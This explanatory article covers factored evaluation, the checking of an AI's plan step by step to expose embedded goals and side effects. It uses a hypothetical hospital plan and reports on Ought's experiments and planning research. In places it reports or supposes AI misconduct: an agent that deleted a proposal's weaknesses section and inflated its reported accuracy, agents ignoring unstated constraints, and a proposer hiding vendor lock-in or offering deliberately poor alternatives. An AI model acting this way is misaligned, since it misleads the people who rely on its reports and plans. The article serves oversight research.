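# Factored evaluation: checking a plan part by part to find hidden goals and side effects

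## What factored evaluation is and what a plan's summary can hide

Factored evaluation is a method for judging an answer or a plan that is too long or too specialised for one person to judge whole. Someone splits the judging into small questions and gives each to a separate judge, who sees little beyond the part they are judging. The judges' verdicts are then combined into a verdict on the whole. The American non-profit Ought began experiments with the method in March 2019, hoping that people could use it to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It could be used, for example, to check an AI's plan before anyone carries it out.

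### The hospital plan

In a hypothetical example, a hospital director asks an AI system for a plan to halve waiting times in the emergency department within a year. The system returns twelve steps under a short summary that lists better triage, more weekend staff and new scheduling software. The summary is accurate, and a busy director may well approve the plan based on it.

The steps contain much more than the summary. In step 2, the hospital sends patients with minor complaints to a clinic whose queue it does not count. In step 5, it signs a ten-year exclusive contract for the software. Steps 3, 7 and 11 move the staff rotas, purchasing and patient records into that software. Each move saves time, but after all three the hospital can no longer run without the software.

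The proposer is the person or AI system that writes a plan. An embedded goal is an aim that the plan's details serve but that the person who asked for the plan did not set. This definition does not depend on the proposer's intentions, so dependence on the software counts as an embedded goal whether the system was aiming for it or just picked the quickest option three times. A side effect is a consequence of the plan that its stated goal does not need. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) uses the term more broadly, for any change that an AI system's actions cause and its objective did not specify, such as a robot breaking a valuable vase on its way somewhere. Read literally, that would include the weekend staff's wages, which nobody wrote into the objective. The narrower definition excludes the wages because the plan needs them, but it still includes the broken vase.

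These goals and side effects differ greatly in what a reader needs to notice them. The contract in step 5 is a single-step effect, meaning an embedded goal or side effect that a reader can see in one step alone. The director missed it only because the summary described it as "new scheduling software" and gave no further detail. Anyone who reads step 5 will find the ten-year term and the exclusivity, though it may take some procurement experience to be alarmed by them.

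The dependence on the software is a distributed aim, meaning an embedded goal that appears only when someone reads several steps together. Someone who reads only step 7 sees purchasing move to a faster system and has no reason to object. Reading more carefully will not help, because nothing is wrong with the step itself.

The uncounted queue is an omitted effect, a consequence that the plan's text does not state and that a reader needs outside knowledge to see. The plan's twelve steps don't explain how the hospital compiles its figures. The queue is also part of the reason the plan appears to work. The reported average falls when patients leave the count, so the hospital could report meeting its target while some of those patients wait just as long in another building.

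### Splitting the work and splitting the judging

Factored evaluation is a form of factored cognition, which means doing a large thinking task by splitting it into small ones, each done by someone who sees little of the rest. Ought's *Factored Cognition* treats it as an open question whether people who do not know the big picture can solve difficult problems by combining small contributions. Limiting what each person sees is meant to help with machine learning, even though people who know less usually make worse decisions. A system can learn from records of people thinking in short, explicit steps with little context, and developers could then repeatedly apply what it has learned to solve larger problems. If good decisions came only from one well-informed person's long private reflection, there would be no such records.

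Either the work or the judging can be split. In factored generation, participants divide the task, solve the pieces and assemble a result. In Ought's example, a participant has to list all the nouns in a sentence. In factored evaluation, the candidate answers already exist, and the participant has to say whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the same question. For the hospital, factored generation would mean that many people each design part of the plan, whereas in factored evaluation the AI system writes the whole plan and only the inspection is divided.

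Ought ran generation experiments until March 2019 and then switched. Later that year Ought gave four reasons.

One was that it makes little sense to use decomposition to rebuild an ability that somebody already has. If an expert or a trained system can produce good answers, people should use those answers directly, provided they can tell good answers from bad ones. In 2019 machine learning systems could not reason about open-ended questions, so Ought used human participants, and the argument was partly a bet on future systems. Language models can now write a twelve-step plan on request, and the hard part is telling whether the plan is good.

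Ought also observed that checking is often easier than doing. For example, confirming that a filled-in Sudoku is correct takes far less effort than solving it. Plans are somewhat harder to check than this comparison suggests, because the rules of Sudoku fully define a correct solution and the grid contains every relevant fact. The hospital's uncounted queue, by contrast, isn't recorded anywhere.

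The size of the job mattered too. Breaking up any task of interesting complexity produced an enormous tree of subtasks. Ought considered letting experts summarise whole branches, so that participants could concentrate on the difficult ones, and letting adversaries pick which branches to open, with a win for any adversary who found a place where the decomposition failed. But a scheme with experts who supply answers and opponents who hunt for mistakes is already close to factored evaluation. (The trees turned out to grow large in factored evaluation as well.)

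The last reason for choosing factored evaluation is that it produces a score, which can serve as the reward in training. Factored generation produces demonstrations, which are examples of the behaviour people want. A system that cannot copy a demonstration exactly will depart from it somewhere, and the demonstration gives no measure of how much the departure matters. If a system reproduces eleven steps of a model hospital plan and changes the twelfth, the demonstration does not show whether the result is nearly as good or ruined. The drawback of using a score is that training pushes a system towards whatever raises it, including anything objectionable the judges regularly fail to notice. Demonstrations do not create quite that pressure. Ought did not treat the choice as final, and expected that working systems would probably combine generation and evaluation or use some other mechanism with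 the strengths of both.

### The laser-eye-surgery example

Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, explained the method in June 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, using the example of someone who wears glasses and is deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. Many experts, human or machine, know enough to help. Stuhlmüller asked the audience to suppose that none of them cares about the person and that each tries only to get the highest possible score for the answer.

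Suppose a person asks two experts whether to have surgery. One advises against it because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. The other recommends it because it will pay for itself over ten years and save time. To a layperson, both answers look equally good. Checking the experts' full reasoning would require the expertise the person was asking them for, and for many such decisions the results come too late, or are too hard to interpret, to show who was right.

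So the person, who is the judge here, asks a smaller question about which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts on this decision discuss. One answer lists appearance, cost and the risk of complications, and another lists fraud and cancer risk. The judge can read the ten posts to see which answer matches them, and can check the factors mentioned in the most recent clinical trial the same way. A harder question is what to do given how surgery and glasses compare on those factors. Nobody can look that up, but reliable answers about the factors leave the judge much less to decide. Experts who want a high score do best to answer the small questions well. If the scheme works, the same incentive then applies to the harder questions, one level at a time, up to the one the judge could not have assessed directly.

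Whether factored evaluation works depends heavily on which small questions people think to ask. Ten Reddit posts might all omit a complication that appears after fifteen years. The judge would then correctly choose the more accurate summary of the posts without learning about the complication. The hospital's director has the same problem. Anyone can answer "How long does the contract in step 5 run?" by reading a paragraph. The question about the clinic's queue is just as easy to answer, but someone has to think of it first.

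The surgery question was an illustration, and Stuhlmüller thought it was too hard for the first experiments. His demonstration used a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. A judge who had not read the article saw two answers to whether the project could have worked. One said it failed because of fundamental problems with the approach, and the other said it failed because military commanders opposed it. Subquestions led to an argument that the television programme *MythBusters* had shown a pykrete boat to be possible, and then to a choice between two quotations. According to one, the programme's makers had built a small boat but doubted that the method would work for an aircraft carrier. The judge could easily choose between the quotations. One expert was told to be accurate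 and the other to trick the judge, so the setup also tested whether a judge could get to the truth despite opposition.

### What an evaluation has to bring out

In *Debate update*, the AI safety researchers Barnes and Christiano offer a standard for how much an evaluation should reveal. If a model recommends a plan because it believes the plan will have particular consequences, it should also tell us what those consequences are. The standard concerns harm from misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what people want, rather than harm from incompetence. In such a case, the model can foresee what a dangerous plan will do and that people will dislike it. A supervisor who knew everything the model knew would also see the danger and could train the model not to make such plans. But for most questions about a plan's consequences, nobody has a correct answer to check against. A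 supervisor who rewards the answer that seems best will tend to reward what sounds plausible, which may not be the model's best answer.

Under this standard, if the system recommended step 2 because an uncounted queue would lower the reported average, it had to tell the director so, and a summary about "better triage" falls well short. But if the system's planning never registered the combined effect of steps 3, 7 and 11, it had no forecast to disclose, and it could meet the standard in full while leaving the hospital tied to one product. The standard is best read as a minimum, since a director would want to know about that dependence however it arose. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Safe plan identification and verification*, set a requirement closer to the director's need. He asked that a general AI that carries out tasks for a user be able to produce a plan without bad side effects, and that the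 user be able to verify, through a series of further questions, that the plan is acceptable.

A request for a plan leaves most of the details open, and whoever fills them in may also set some of the goals. Developers expect AI systems to fill these gaps. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats missing details as a normal part of multi-step work, and so requires the assistant and the user to share an understanding of which sub-goals and side effects are acceptable. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, asks for good judgment where instructions do not address a situation. That judgment can go wrong. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent running on GPT-5 was given a vague instruction to make sure that a proposal was accepted. It deleted the section on weaknesses and raised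 the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%. *AM-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern across many tasks. When a task's constraints were vague or missing, agents completed it only 2.1 percentage points less often than with full instructions, but their compliance with those constraints fell by 73 points. Someone who checks only whether the task was completed will miss these violations. These agents were carrying out tasks, not submitting plans for approval, but the director who asked for shorter waits and did not mention contracts left the same kind of gap.

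Amplification and debate share factored evaluation's aim of helping people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Amplification gives an evaluator helpers who answer subquestions, so that the group judges better than the evaluator would alone. Ought gives the example of a person who has fifteen minutes for a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom might also have 100 assistants. In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them, often on one narrow point. Barnes and Christiano describe the original hope that debaters could examine small parts of an argument far too large for the judge to read, and so show whether the whole argument deserved trust.

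## Finding out what each step of a plan is for

Before separate judges can evaluate parts of a plan, someone has to divide the plan into parts and decide what to ask about each one. Those choices largely determine which hidden effects the judges could find. Some of the questions have exact versions in automated planning, the branch of AI in which programs search for sequences of actions that reach a goal. Researchers in that field have long studied which steps a plan doesn't need and which goal a series of steps suggests.

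### Where to cut

The simplest way to divide a plan is by action, with one judge for each step. The hospital plan is already divided this way, into twelve steps. But a single step can include several decisions. In step 5, the hospital buys the scheduling software, commits to it for ten years and shuts out other suppliers. A judge asked whether the hospital needs step 5 would correctly say yes, because the hospital can't use software it hasn't bought. The judge is more likely to object if the purchase, the ten-year term and the exclusivity are listed as separate items.

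An evaluator can instead divide the plan by its claimed consequences. The evaluator lists what the plan is supposed to achieve, such as "the average wait falls by 20 minutes because minor cases leave the department", and gives a judge each claim along with the steps behind it. The judge has to work out whether those steps would cause the claimed effect, and may well ask which patients the average includes. However, the list leaves out effects that nobody has claimed, such as tying the hospital to one product.

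When the evaluation is divided by affected party, each judge represents one person or group: patients with minor complaints, the clinic's staff, the purchasing office, or whoever runs the hospital in five years. The judge reads the whole plan but asks only what that party could do before the plan and can no longer do after it. The judge for the future director sees steps 3, 7 and 11 together, which a judge of a single step does not. This reading takes longer, though, and no judge represents a party missing from the list.

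However the evaluator divides the plan, "What does this step do?" is a weak question, because an honest answer can leave out why the step is there. Polyak and Tate, in *Rationale in Planning*, sort the reasons behind plans into causality, dependencies and decisions. For a single step, these categories suggest asking what it brings about, which later steps rely on it, and which alternatives the proposer turned down. All three answers count against the exclusivity clause. It brings about nothing the goal needs, no later step relies on it, and the alternative was an ordinary contract.

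### Who makes the cuts

The proposer can divide the plan most easily, because it may already have a record of how the steps fit together. *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, by Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, describes how to generate explanations for a plan's users from the causal, temporal and hierarchical relations between its actions. But whoever divides the plan can also hide things inside a step. A proposer that wanted the exclusive contract could put it in a step called "procure software".

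An evaluator has no such motive but knows less about the plan, and may divide it wherever it is easiest to follow. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, studied how 806 people choose subgoals. Each participant learned to navigate one of 30 randomly drawn networks of eight locations. During a trip, the screen showed only the connections from the current location. The locations appeared in random order around a circle, so distance on the screen did not indicate distance in the network. After 60 trips, participants saw ten pairs of start and destination. For each pair, they named a location they would visit along the way and, in a second round, one they would set as a subgoal.

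Betweenness centrality, which measures how often a location lies on the shortest routes through the network, best predicted participants' choices. The second-best predictor was a model in which people pick subgoals that keep the mental search for a route short. Both fitted better than theories in which people recover the hidden structure of their surroundings or look for a compact description of good routes. The evidence relies heavily on participants' own reports. When several routes were equally short, their earlier trips agreed with the subgoals they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% by chance.

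These participants were planning their own routes rather than inspecting someone else's plan. But if evaluators divide plans in the same way, they will divide the hospital plan at its hubs, such as the day the new software goes live. Dividing it there helps them follow how the plan works, but it doesn't separate the exclusivity clause from the purchase. A model used as the evaluator may divide the plan in similar places, since *Learning to Decompose* reports human-like subgoal preferences in neural networks that learned to traverse graphs.

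It makes sense for the proposer to state which condition each step is meant to bring about, and for the evaluator to check those statements and divide the steps further where they combine too much.

### The deletion test

A reviewer can check a step's stated purpose by deleting the step and seeing whether the plan still reaches its goal. In automated planning this is part of plan justification. A formal plan describes each action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true beforehand, and its effects, the facts it makes true or false. *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* (Fink and Yang, 1993) says that a step establishes a fact for a later step if it makes the fact true, the later step needs it, and no step in between asserts or removes it. Tracing these links back from the goal shows what each step contributes.

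Fink and Yang define several grades of justification. Under the weakest, backward justification, a step passes if it establishes a fact required by the goal or by another step that passes. This is quick to compute but lets useless steps through. Suppose someone who wants a cup of hot water pours it from a hot kettle and then puts the cup in a microwave. The microwave step passes because it is the last step to make the water hot, even though the water was already hot.

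Well-justification is a stricter test, which a step passes only if the plan fails without it. The microwave step no longer passes. But in a plan to fill a cup with water, empty it, refill it and put it in the microwave, the emptying and refilling steps both pass, even though the plan would work with both removed. Removing only the emptying makes the plan fail because a full cup can't be filled, and removing only the refilling means the cup goes into the microwave empty.

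Perfect justification rules this out by requiring that no group of steps can be removed with the plan still reaching its goal. Finding a perfectly justified version of a plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly for every plan. Trying every group is feasible only for short plans. A twelve-step plan has 4,095 possible groups, which a computer with a formal model can check easily but which are far too many for human judges, and a forty-step plan has more than a trillion.

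Fink and Yang's compromise is greedy justification. The program deletes a step, then keeps deleting any steps that have become impossible until the remaining steps all work. If they still reach the goal, the step it deleted first was unnecessary. For example, deleting "empty the cup" makes the refilling impossible, so the program deletes both steps, and the remaining steps still reach the goal. For a plan in a fixed order, the running time of the whole procedure grows with the square of the number of steps, multiplied by the number of preconditions and effects.

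### The hospital plan under deletion

For the hospital plan, the evaluator deletes one part at a time and checks whether waiting times change. Without the exclusivity in step 5, the hospital would still have the same software and rotas, so waiting times would stay the same and the test flags the exclusivity. It also flags most of the ten-year term, since years two to ten cannot shorten anyone's wait in year one. The evaluator has to test each clause of step 5 separately, because deleting the whole step also removes the software, which makes waits longer, and so the whole step would pass, including the exclusivity and the ten-year term.

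Steps 3, 7 and 11 each pass because each saves time. Perfect justification is stricter because it also exposes groups of steps that the goal can do without. It would not help here, because deleting all three steps together loses even more time.

Step 2 also passes. If the hospital deletes it, patients with minor complaints return to the count and the reported average rises. The step passes because it removes these patients from the count, and that effect should worry the director.

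The wording of the test also matters. Suppose the hospital's average wait is 240 minutes, the target is 120 and the plan would reach 110. Without a step that saves six minutes, the plan would still meet the target, at 116. An evaluator who asks only whether the plan would meet its target without a given step would therefore flag this one and every other small improvement, although the hospital cannot drop them all and still meet the target.

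A flagged step is also not necessarily a bad one. Precautions fail the deletion test almost by definition. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. A safe plan puts the knife in a drawer and closes the drawer. The robot can put down the knife without closing the drawer, so the test would flag that step. In the hospital example, the test would also flag a monthly check on the patients who went to the clinic.

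*LAMB* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, uses a narrower definition, under which an action is redundant only if it reveals no new information, changes nothing relevant to the task and satisfies no precondition of a later step. Reviewers must also judge the action by what was known beforehand, so a search that found nothing does not become redundant in hindsight. Under this definition, the monthly check is not redundant, because it produces information, but closing the drawer is redundant unless the child's safety counts as part of the task.

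A step can also pass for a poor reason. *DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive AI agents, deleted each of 314 points on the reference routes through 25 tasks, and 309 of the deletions made the target unreachable. The paper cautions that, because the tasks enforce prerequisites, this proves only that the route needs those points, not that the content found there affects the decision. For four of the tasks, it therefore also edited the content, for example by changing a key fact or removing a piece of evidence, and confirmed that the decision responded as expected.

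A proposer can make a step necessary in the same way when writing a plan. If the plan says that weekend rotas cannot start until purchasing has moved into the software, step 7 passes because of a claim the proposer wrote. The judge has to check whether the hospital really works that way.

Deleting a step also leaves the rest of the plan fixed, so it doesn't show whether a better plan might do without that step. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) addresses the question "Why is this action used, rather than not being used?" by removing the action from the planner's options and making a new plan. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, likewise let users compare a plan with one made under a restriction.

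For the hospital, it is often more useful to ask what the system would propose if a step were forbidden. If the director forbids moving patient records into the scheduling software, the system might suggest a daily transfer from the old records system, which lengthens the average wait by one minute. The director can then weigh that extra minute against becoming more dependent on the software. However, the comparison is only reliable if the system tries to find a good alternative, and one that favoured the software could deliberately suggest a poor one.

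### Inferring a goal from the steps

Deletion tests a plan against its stated goal. Goal recognition instead starts with the steps and infers which of several goals best explains them. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) counts a goal as explaining the steps only if some optimal plan for that goal includes them. This rules out every goal as soon as the planner does something slightly inefficient.

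A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a probability. Let O be the observed steps and G a candidate goal. A planning program computes the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains all of O in order, and the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not. The difference between them is

Δ(G) = cost of G with O − cost of G without O

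and the probability of seeing the steps if the planner is pursuing G is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ(G)))

where β is a positive number that sets how strongly planners prefer cheap plans. Multiplying this by the prior probability of G, and scaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the probability of each goal. A goal scores well when the observed steps make it cheaper to reach.

In one of their examples, someone walks across a grid towards one of six destinations. A straight move costs 1 and a diagonal move costs √2. A route to destination A that includes the walker's first six moves costs about 11.2, and one that doesn't costs about 8.1, a difference of about 3.2. For destination C, the difference is about 0.8. With β set to 1, the moves have a probability of about 0.04 if the walker is heading for A and 0.30 if heading for C, so C is the better guess.

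The hospital director could compare two candidate goals: shorter waits and lasting dependence on the software. The costs below are invented, and β is again 1.

| Observed steps | Candidate goal | Cost with | Cost without | Δ | P(O given G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 3, 7 and 11 | Shorter waits | 10 | 11 | −1 | 0.73 |
| Steps 3, 7 and 11 | Dependence | 6 | 9 | −3 | 0.95 |
| Exclusivity clause | Shorter waits | 12 | 10 | +2 | 0.12 |
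| Exclusivity clause | Dependence | 6 | 9 | −3 | 0.95 |

If the director starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely, steps 3, 7 and 11 raise the probability of dependence from 50% to only 57%, while the exclusivity clause raises it to 89%. If the director starts at a more realistic 5%, the figures are 6% and 30%. The three steps are weak evidence because they also help with waiting times. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if the steps have a probability of 0.73 under the innocent goal, they can't be much more probable under any rival goal. An embedded goal that advances entirely through useful steps will therefore be hard to detect with this calculation.

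Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six sets of problems. In one set, a hacker attacks a group of servers, with an average of 15 possible goals per problem. With an exact planner and only 10% of the hacker's actions visible, the true goal was always among the top-scoring ones, and on average 1.8 goals shared the top score. A reader of a written plan has the advantage of seeing every step. But the method assumes that actions have fixed effects, that everyone knows the starting situation, and that agents tend to prefer efficient plans. A proposer trying to hide its goal might accept a less efficient plan. The method also ranks only the goals on the list, so it won't score dependence unless the director thinks to include it.

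### Side effects on other people

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) provides a formal counterpart to cutting by affected party. It uses the broader definition of a side effect and distinguishes three kinds. A fluent side effect is a changed fact that was not specified in the goal ("fluent" is the planning term for a fact that can change). A goal side effect occurs when someone else could have reached a goal before the plan but cannot after it. A policy side effect occurs when someone's existing way of reaching a goal stops working, even if another way remains.

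In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot enter an oily square. If the truck takes the direct route, a beaver can't reach a tree or some wood that it may want, and a raccoon can't reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. If it cleans the right ones, only one of the three goals remains blocked, although the raccoon has to take a new path to the fountain.

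Klassen and colleagues turn such harms into penalties that an ordinary planning program can minimise. A plan is penalised for each goal on a list that it makes unreachable for the goal's owner. Minimising the number of changed facts was a poor substitute. In the truck example, it reduced the changed facts from 17 to 13 but left all three animal goals blocked. Protecting the goals directly left only one blocked, but planning took 38 seconds, compared with half a second for ordinary planning.

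This approach can detect the hospital's dependence on the software. The person who can no longer reach a goal may be the one who made the plan, acting again later. The hospital can switch to another supplier within three months today, but not after steps 3, 7 and 11. Because the check compares the situations before and after the whole plan, it can find this loss even though no single step caused it. However, someone has to list switching suppliers as a goal to protect. The method also checks only what is possible immediately after the plan ends, and it needs a description detailed enough to represent the harm. For example, a program can't detect a growing clinic queue if the description of the hospital leaves out the queue.

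Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, deal with descriptions that leave things out. They look for four kinds of risk:

- A step might undo something that the goal or a later step needs.
- A step might have a precondition that nobody listed.
- A listed precondition might be false when the step's turn comes.
- The plan might rely on an effect that nobody listed.

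Only the first two kinds of risk can arise in a plan that succeeds according to the description of its steps, and a program can find them in one backward pass through the steps. Experts can remove a risk by stating, for example, that a step does not affect a particular fact. Garland and Lesh prove that if the description is correct, even if incomplete, a plan that succeeds according to it and has no remaining risks will succeed in practice.

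Plans with some risks can still succeed, but counting the risks helps in choosing between plans. In a test on artificial problems, where plans differed only in the order of seven actions, 76.7% of all plans succeeded, compared with 87.6% of the tenth with the fewest risks. When the plans differed in their choice of actions, the figures were 74.7% and 85.4%.

These are risks that the plan will fail, so they don't include the uncounted queue, which does not make the hospital miss its target. But the director can add a condition to the goal, such as "no patient waits longer at another site". Every step then carries a risk until someone who knows the hospital confirms that the step doesn't violate the condition. A twelve-step plan needs at most twelve of these small questions, including one about step 2, and separate judges can answer them. The director still has to think of the condition, but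 no longer has to guess which step might violate it.

### Plans written by language models

All these methods need a formal model of the actions, but a language model's plan is usually prose. Recent researchers have mostly dealt with this by writing the formal model first. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave language models 50 tasks in ordinary language and checked every step of their plans against a hidden formal version. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the systems recognised this in under 10% of attempts. That failure matters for a request like the hospital director's, because the director needs to know if nobody can honestly halve waiting times in a year.

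Zhang and colleagues checked plans for danger as well as success. Their 12,279 robot tasks include conditions under which an action becomes harmful, such as putting a knife on a table when a child is near. The checking program had access to these conditions, but the planning models did not. On the harder tasks, the best planner of the 23 models tested failed to produce a workable plan only 0.4% of the time, yet more than a quarter of its plans were dangerous. An automatic check can therefore find effects that a plan leaves out, as long as someone has written the relevant knowledge into the checker. For the hospital, that person would have to know how the clinic's queue works.

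Having a language model write the formal version would save that labour, but the translation can introduce errors. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested models both as planners and as writers of formal descriptions in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*. Adding a one-sentence constraint to a task consistently halved performance. "The hospital must be able to change supplier" is this sort of constraint, and if the model mistranslates it, the check could approve a plan that violates it.

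In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) used language models to infer goals directly. The models received a formal description of the actions, a list of candidate goals and some or all of a plan's steps. With every step visible, a conventional program included the true goal in its answer 98.8% of the time. The figure was 96.9% for OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, 78.5% for GPT-5.4 and 44.8% for the older GPT-4o. GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it, which suggests that it was guessing from what people usually want in such situations. A judge that guesses this way would conclude that the goal of a hospital plan was shorter waits. All the models chose from a list, so the results don't show whether a model would think of an unlisted goal.

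Something like the deletion test can be run without a formal model. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, asked language models to mark unnecessary, contradictory or missing steps in records of people doing household tasks. In a single pass, OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of the faults that human annotators had marked, and 93% of its objections were correct. DeepSeek-R1 made no false objections but found only 68% of the faults. The models tended to miss objects that someone picked up early and used much later, and they sometimes objected to necessary preparation. Both errors come from losing track of how distant steps connect. The faults were also innocent mistakes, such as picking up a remote control while cooking, whereas a proposer that wanted an exclusive contract could give a plausible reason for it.

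## Judging one step without seeing the rest

A program can check a formal plan, but an ordinary plan needs judges who can tell whether one part is sound without seeing the others. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach et al., Ought, January 2020) reports the most direct test of whether people can do this, though it used arguments about film reviews instead of plans.

### The film-review experiment

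An expert read a randomly chosen review by the American film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and in either case argued for it by building a claim tree. The main claim, or root claim, is at the top, subclaims support it, and short quotations from the review support each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step with rebuttals, which also had to be quotations. A rebuttal could show, for instance, that the first expert had taken a line out of context.

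Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the tree. Some saw the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and judged how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and judged how likely the subclaim was given the quotations. Both groups gave a probability from 0% to 100% and a written explanation. In debate, by contrast, the judge usually reads the whole exchange before choosing a winner.

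Ought made three versions of every tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotations for and against it. The depth-2 version added the subclaims and had 4.2 steps on average. The analysis covers the 49 of 51 trees for which at least four people had judged every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them on depth-2 trees.

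Ought used a percentile and a threshold to turn several judgments of a step into one verdict. The 50th percentile is the middle answer, and the 1st is practically the lowest. If four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. The step passes if this number is above the threshold. A low percentile gives more influence to sceptical judges, because one or two low answers can fail a step that everyone else finds convincing.

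Ought then combined the steps with the weakest-link rule, which accepts the whole only if every part passes. The rule suits arguments because one broken step can leave the conclusion unsupported, however good the other steps are. It also suited Ought because Ought cared most about avoiding false acceptances, where a false claim passes, and would tolerate more false rejections, where a true claim fails.

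### Results at three depths

Judges could not tell true claims from false ones by their wording alone. At depth 0 the median answer was 50% for both kinds, and when judges had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. They did better with evidence. At each depth, Ought looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims accepted) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

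| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, so they appear to include the two that the main analysis leaves out.

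The improvement from depth 1 to depth 2 is very small. Judges accepted eleven claims at each depth, and the difference in precision comes from one false claim. Ought concluded that the results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly. An evaluator who rejected every claim would have been right about 25 of the 49 trees, compared with 34 for the depth-2 judges.

Ought also chose these settings after seeing the data. There are about 10,000 whole-number combinations of percentile and threshold, and only 49 trees to test them on, so some combinations will look good by luck. The depth-0 row shows how this can happen. Those judges had no evidence at all, yet the search still found a setting with perfect precision, by accepting just two claims. Ought published the depth-2 figures for three other settings, and the counts below follow from them:

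| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Someone who had decided in advance to use the middle judgment and a 75% threshold, a reasonable-sounding choice, would have found the method barely better than rejecting everything.

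The results depend heavily on the settings because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Judges also tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average answer was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. This helps explain why the best depth-2 setting uses the 1st percentile. With seven or eight judgments per step, the 1st percentile is close to the lowest judgment, so it mainly shows whether any single judge had serious doubts.

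The weakest steps still gave some evidence of whether the root claim was true. Using the 25th percentile of the judgments, nine of the trees with false root claims had a step below 25%, compared with one of the trees with true root claims. Judges who saw one step each therefore found a very weak step in about a third of the false arguments, and they rarely rated a step in a true argument that low.

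### Missing evidence

Ought examined the errors more closely using the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. It counted nine false acceptances, although its published precision and accuracy imply eight. Judges did not notice that key evidence was missing in eight of the nine trees, and single steps were too complex in eight. Seven trees had both problems.

One of these trees concerned a film that China had banned. The root claim was that the reviewer was glad that the film's political statement had spread around the world despite the ban. The expert gave four subclaims:

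- The reviewer emphasises what the film says politically about the interpretation of Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes the film's politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

A judge had to assume that all four subclaims were true and decide whether the root claim followed. It did not, because none of them established that the politics was what excited the reviewer. A reviewer could describe a film's politics at length but be glad for some other reason that people were seeing it, and this reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The root claim may still seem to follow, because the subclaims mention politics three times and excitement once. The second expert could not point out the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no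 line in the review is about the subclaims.

People are generally bad at noticing this kind of gap. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people whether a school whose water supply was drying up should merge with another. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. The others read only one side's three arguments and the neutral fact. Although they had only about half the information, they rated it as adequate as the control group rated theirs, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident in their recommendation, scoring 71 on a 100-point scale compared with the control group's 65.

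Ought's judges knew they were seeing only part of an argument. That should have made them more careful, but a judge can know that something is missing without knowing what it is or whether it matters.

In other false acceptances, the quotations were misleading out of context. One claim said that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described the film as being about "slumming brats". Read alone, these make high-school students fairly likely. The review as a whole makes them very unlikely, since it mentions, for example, that one of the group is a college graduate. Ought described the pattern in probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the quotation and t the full text:

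P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The evidence that counters the quotation may be spread over a review of 5,000 characters, while the second expert had room for only about 200 characters. A judge can therefore reason correctly from the quotation and still be wrong.

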